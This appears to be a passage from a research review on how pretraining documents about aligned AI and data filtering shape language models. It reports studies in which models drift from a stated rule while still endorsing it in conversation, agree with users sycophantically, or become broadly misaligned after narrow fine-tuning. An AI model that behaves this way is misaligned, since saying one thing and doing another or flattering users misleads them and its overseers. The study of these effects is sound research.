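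*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily contrary examples undo this effect. In its invented setting, an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. It can follow a charter, which assigns work by rules that ignore price, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about charter-following dispatchers. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

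When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, so that the assistant picked the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. A model trained on documents about profit was also easy to shift, and its rate of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%.

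The 2% figure makes the documents look weaker than they were, because those 164 examples were the only ones in fine-tuning that distinguished the two motives. But flattery presents the same difficulty. An honest assistant and an eager-to-please one would give similar answers in most conversations and differ only when the user is wrong. If human raters reward agreement in even a small share of those cases, they could override many documents about honest AI.

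After the conflicting examples, the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so its stated views did not reveal the change in its behavior. A model could similarly tell users that it values frank criticism and then praise whatever they show it.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without showing a dispatcher applying them. This suggests that general praise of honesty would reduce sycophancy less than stories in which an AI tells someone their sums are wrong.

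Most of these results come from one run in a simple fictional world, and the researchers expect that leading companies have better methods. Some of the other 2026 work they review is more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that training a model on documents about its constitution, a statement of the values it should have, improved its conduct in unfamiliar agentic tests, and some of the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues also found benefits from such documents, but weaker ones when a model had to resist active pressure, as it must to avoid capitulating.

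Tice and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. All four models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents. Harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises left their misalignment rates roughly where they were at the end of post-training.

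### The sycophancy questions

Tice and colleagues report scores for whole question sets, so their results don't show whether aligned documents reduced sycophancy. A large drop in power-seeking answers could improve the overall score even if sycophancy stayed the same. The base models also differed little in agreeableness on personality tests, which doesn't suggest a broad change in manner. Since the models and questions are public, other researchers could rescore the models on the sycophancy questions alone.

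Even a good score there wouldn't show that a model will disagree with a user who insists. That is harder than choosing "express uncertainty" from two written options, and the models weren't tested on it. Researchers could write documents in which an AI keeps a correct answer under pressure and gives up a wrong one when the evidence changes. They could then add these documents at different points in training and measure how often the model gives in during actual conversations after post-training. Both kinds of story would be needed, because a model trained only on stories of AIs standing firm might learn to ignore valid corrections.

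## What demotion costs in coverage and capability

Whether developers remove a source, demote it or outweigh it with better text, the model learns less from the people who wrote it. How much coverage and capability the model loses depends on whose text scores badly and on what replaces it. Most of the evidence comes from audits of filters, because researchers can compare a corpus before and after filtering. Developers would probably demote text using the same word lists and quality scores that filters use. The audits measured which text filters remove, and the training experiments measured toxicity and general capability, but none of them measured sycophancy.

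### What a list of banned words removes

C4, the web corpus that Li and colleagues mixed with 4chan posts, was an early case. Its developers dropped every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter to see what it had removed.

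The word blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages (about 8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

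Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's variety of English, using a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages, which implies a share of about 0.11% before the list was applied. A model trained on tweets may misjudge the dialect of longer pages, but only very large errors could explain a gap this size.

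*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the same list and three other filters on web pages from 2024. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, that list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% and 5.7%).

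These rates show that the choice of filter changes which groups' mentions are removed. Because the rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how often a filter removes mentions of each group from the web as a whole.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. For example, a toxicity classifier had flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. The researchers oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary text may be lower.

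### Whose writing scores well

Quality classifiers affect coverage less visibly than word lists, because no single word explains a low score. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which is trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular pages shared on Reddit from ordinary web pages. The researchers used it to score 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers.

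Schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held equal, a school in a fully urban county scored 6.9 points higher out of 100 than one in a fully rural county. Doubling local home values added about 1 point. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

Subject matter had larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. The scores didn't reflect accuracy, since articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones. On essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the classifier's score much better than the examiner's grade did.

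In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found similar effects across the web. They collected 10.3 million websites that each had a page describing the site's creator, then applied ten filters to another page from each site. Some filters scored quality, and others checked whether the text was in English. They compared the scoring filters by which pages fell in the lowest and highest tenths of scores.

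| Text the classifier treats as good | Among the most often removed with the lowest tenth | Among the most often kept with the highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit | Home inspectors (33%), estate agents (23%) | News correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) |
| Pages shared on Reddit | Home inspectors (31%), estate agents (25%) | Game developers (43%), data scientists (35%) |
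| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) | News correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) | Sopranos (33%), conductors (32%) |

If scores were unrelated to occupation, every figure would be close to 10%. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers work like topic filters. They had expected organisations to score better than individuals because organisations can pay editors, but individuals scored better.

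The English filters caused a separate loss. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained two languages, and others contained names that the software didn't recognise as English. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that pipelines still filter out minority dialects and languages with little text online.

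### What a classifier's score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why a classifier can give a low score even to text that resembles its good examples. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of good examples and web pages would give document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the document's probabilities under the two collections. Suppose that arguments between strangers make up 2% of the good examples and 4% of the web, while encyclopedia entries about moths make up 0.1% and 0.01%. If the classifier could see only which kind of text it had, arguments would score 0.33 and moths 0.91. Arguments are 20 times as common as moths among the good examples, but they score lower because the web contains so many of them.

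The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring part of a large web corpus, trying several cut-offs and several sets of good examples. Stricter selection usually improved accuracy on school science questions, but it often made the models worse at predicting the good examples, sometimes worse than a model trained on unselected text. High-scoring text therefore seems to be useful for certain benchmarks and unlike the rest of the web.

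They also tested whether training on high-scoring text helps with low-scoring text. When they made bad documents by scrambling the words, models trained on cleaner text were often better even at predicting scrambled text. This pattern didn't appear when they sorted text by the classifier's scores. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn the language of low-scoring pages from high-scoring ones.

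Strict selection can also reduce capability. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which Leo Gao found that aggressive quality filtering could worsen performance on a wide range of tasks. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using classifiers mainly to remove bad text at scale, because a small set of excellent text lacks variety.

### How much demotion saves

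The table below applies demotion to two of the audits, assuming that developers sample flagged pages a fifth as often instead of dropping them.

| Pages | Share flagged | Left after removal | Left after demotion to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 58% | 66% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 68% | 74% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 94% | 95% |
| Home inspectors, under the GPT-3 classifier | 33% | 67% | 74% |
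| All pages, under the GPT-3 classifier | 10% | 90% | 92% |

Sampling flagged pages at a fifth of their normal rate avoids only a fifth of the loss that removing them would cause, and the gaps between groups remain wide. Sampling them at half the normal rate would avoid half the loss but keep more of the doubtful text. Flagging pages more accurately would help more than either, because harmless text would keep its full weight.

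### Toxicity filters and narrower ones

To test how filtering affects a model, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and The Pile, using several cut-offs for quality and toxicity. They then measured how often the models produced toxic text, and fine-tuned them to answer questions and to recognise abuse.

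Filtering out low-quality text improved performance on the researchers' tasks, despite leaving less text to train on, but made the models produce more toxic text. Filtering out toxic text made them less toxic but worse at generalising. Quality and toxicity evidently measure different things. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in The Pile but were also among the sources that helped performance most.

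Longpre and colleagues also tried removing the *least* toxic text, which helped with particular tasks. This could make sense for a model that moderates a forum, because it has to recognise abuse but should never write it. Li and colleagues later found that toxic training text made toxicity slightly easier to detect in a model's activations. By analogy, a model that had seen little flattery might be a poor judge of it, though nobody seems to have tested this. That would matter if developers used the model to grade training data or other models' answers.

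Reweighting topics can also help some tasks at the expense of others. *Organize the Web* (2025) describes sorting web pages by topic and format, then choosing weights to suit two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. The average score across nine benchmarks rose from 51.6 to 54.6. But the score on questions about social situations fell from 49.9 to 49.3, and reweighting by topic alone lowered it to 47.8. Differences this small could be due to chance, but an average can hide losses on tasks the developers didn't use to choose the weights.

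A narrow filter seems to do less damage to coverage and capability. *Deep Ignorance* tested filters meant to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter dropped any page with two or more terms from a list of technical words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. The paper reports no loss in unrelated capabilities.

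The filter was still crude because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also tried a less strict version, in which a classifier checked the flagged pages and restored those it rated harmless. This reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, and the checking took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A developer worried about flattery could do the same, with a quick search for likely threads followed by a slower check of each one.

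The good result may not carry over to flattery, though. Text about dangerous biology uses distinctive words and is concentrated in a few subjects, so removing it leaves most other subjects intact. Flattery uses ordinary words and appears in text about recipes, novels and software, so a filter for it would have to remove text from all of these subjects, as a toxicity filter does.

### Replacing 80 billion tokens

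If developers cut the forum to a fifth of its original token count in the hypothetical one-trillion-token run, they must either replace 80 billion tokens or shorten the run.

| Source of the 80 billion tokens | How often the model reads it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New text of similar quality | Once | Finding and cleaning the text |
| The other 900 billion tokens | 1.09 times on average | 80 billion tokens of repeated text |
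| A 20-billion-token set of textbooks, already in the mix | Five times instead of once | Textbooks rise from 2% to 10% of the run |
| Web pages the developers had rejected | Once | The pages may be worse than the forum |
| None | – | 8% less training |

A model usually learns less from a repeated page because it can already predict the text better. With enough repeats, it may learn the exact wording instead of anything more general. Repeating a source also reinforces its faults, so five passes over the textbooks would expose the model to their mistakes five times.

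Spreading the repeats over the other 900 billion tokens should do little harm. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were also trained for slightly more than one pass through their data, with no observed harm. Developers often accept more repetition than this for text they value, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 and Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

Demoting many sources at once means repeating the good data more. If half of the trillion tokens were doubtful and the developers cut them to a fifth, 100 billion doubtful tokens would remain. The good half would have to supply the other 900 billion, so the model would train on it 1.8 times on average.

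### Why the cut-off depends on compute

Repeating good text stops being worthwhile when the model would learn less from another pass over it than from new text of lower quality. When that happens depends on how long the developers can train the model.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of excellent text and 900 billion tokens of ordinary text. An ordinary token is worth 1 unit the first time the model reads it, an excellent token is worth 2, and each repeat is worth 70% of the previous reading. These values are invented to show how the best choice changes with the length of the training run. The table gives total value in billions of units.

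| Training tokens | Excellent text only | All text in natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 200 | 110 |
| 200 billion | 340 | 220 |
| 1 trillion | 648 | 1,100 |

In a short run, the developers should use only the excellent text. In the longest run, of a trillion tokens, that would mean training on it ten times, and the last passes would add very little. The best plan for that run is to use the excellent text twice and fill the rest with 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, which together would be worth as much as 1,140 billion unseen ordinary tokens. Each token in a third pass through the excellent text would be worth only 0.98 of an unseen ordinary token.

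This limits what the experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues show about large models. The researchers always kept enough text to train without repeats, so they could study quality on its own. Their corpus had 32 trillion tokens in several languages, so the top 1% would contain about 320 billion. That is enough for a small model, but a run as long as Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would have to go through it more than 18 times. Keeping the top 20% would provide 6.4 trillion tokens, enough for that run without repeats.

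A developer with more compute should usually demote less text, or demote it less severely. Small trial runs can be misleading because a strict cut-off may work better than a looser one in a trial that never runs out of good text, but worse in the full run.

### Facts that appear in only a few posts

Benchmarks of general ability can also miss the loss of rare facts. Suppose a tip for repairing an old camera appears in ten forum posts and nowhere else. If developers filter out those posts, the model can't learn the tip. If they sample the forum a fifth as often, training will include two of the posts on average, which may be too few.

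The table assumes that developers choose posts independently and that the model needs five readings to learn a fact. The threshold is invented, and real models probably need more readings for some facts than for others.

| Posts containing the fact | Average number sampled | Chance that the model sees none | Chance that it sees at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 33% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 11% | 3% |
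| 20 | 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | Almost 0% | 98% |

If the training run included the whole forum, the model would learn all four facts. After demotion, it would almost certainly learn the fact that appears in 50 posts, but it would almost certainly miss the fact that appears in only five. Demotion therefore has little effect on common knowledge but can amount to removing rare knowledge.

Demoting sources could reduce a model's coverage or capability even if its average loss improves. Xie and colleagues' model got better at predicting even the sources that had lost weight, but most of the tokens in any source are common words and patterns that a model can also learn from other sources. Tests of factual knowledge are more sensitive, and Maini and colleagues' treated model did slightly worse on TriviaQA than their untreated one.

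Other forms of demotion affect rare facts differently. If the forum's loss is multiplied by one fifth, the model still trains on all ten posts, but each produces a weaker update. Placing the forum early also keeps every post, but the model may forget the camera tip, as Wei and colleagues' models forgot passages inserted early. Adding other text and lengthening the run keeps the forum's facts, but also its flattery.

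Developers can sometimes supply missing facts later. The models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked the filtered knowledge but could use it when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. That was a weakness for the researchers' purpose, but the same ability would help a user with a broken camera. The assistant would still have to search for the tip, and a model trained without the tip may have no indication that it exists.

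### Disagreement in low-scoring forums

Forums may also be a hard-to-replace source of disagreement. People there tell strangers that their code is insecure or their business plan won't work, and often explain why. A model could learn from these exchanges to disagree with users when they are wrong. If quality filters remove many of them, demoting low-scoring text could make a model more sycophantic. This is an inference, because none of the audits counted disagreements.

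There is some indirect evidence that quality filters demote short corrections. Gururangan and colleagues found that opinion pieces scored about 5 points lower if they contained first- or second-person pronouns such as "I" or "you", and about 9 points higher each time their length doubled. A short reply such as "I think you've misread the error message" would score badly on both counts. A toxicity filter might also remove a sound correction because it came with an insult.

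However, a classifier trained on forum answers might give some forum corrections a high score. Nait Saada and colleagues took one of their sets of good examples from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms, and the DCLM developers also used ELI5 to train their classifier. But explaining why the sky is blue, as an ELI5 answer might, is different from telling someone that their plan will fail.

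Demoting the forum lowers the share of praise only if the forum is more flattering than the other sources, as it was in the earlier example of replies to bad business plans. Suppose instead that the forum supplies 200,000 replies that praise the plan and 300,000 that criticise it, while other sources supply 400,000 and 100,000. Praise still makes up 60% of the total, but sampling the forum a fifth as often raises that share to 73%.

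Before training, developers could sample forum threads, have a capable grader mark the replies that correct someone with good reason, and compare their quality scores with those of flattering replies. If the corrections scored lower, developers could exempt those threads from demotion. Rewriting the threads as quizzes, as Ettinger and colleagues did with Reddit posts, would be a poor substitute, because a quiz can preserve the facts but omits the exchange in which one stranger corrects another.
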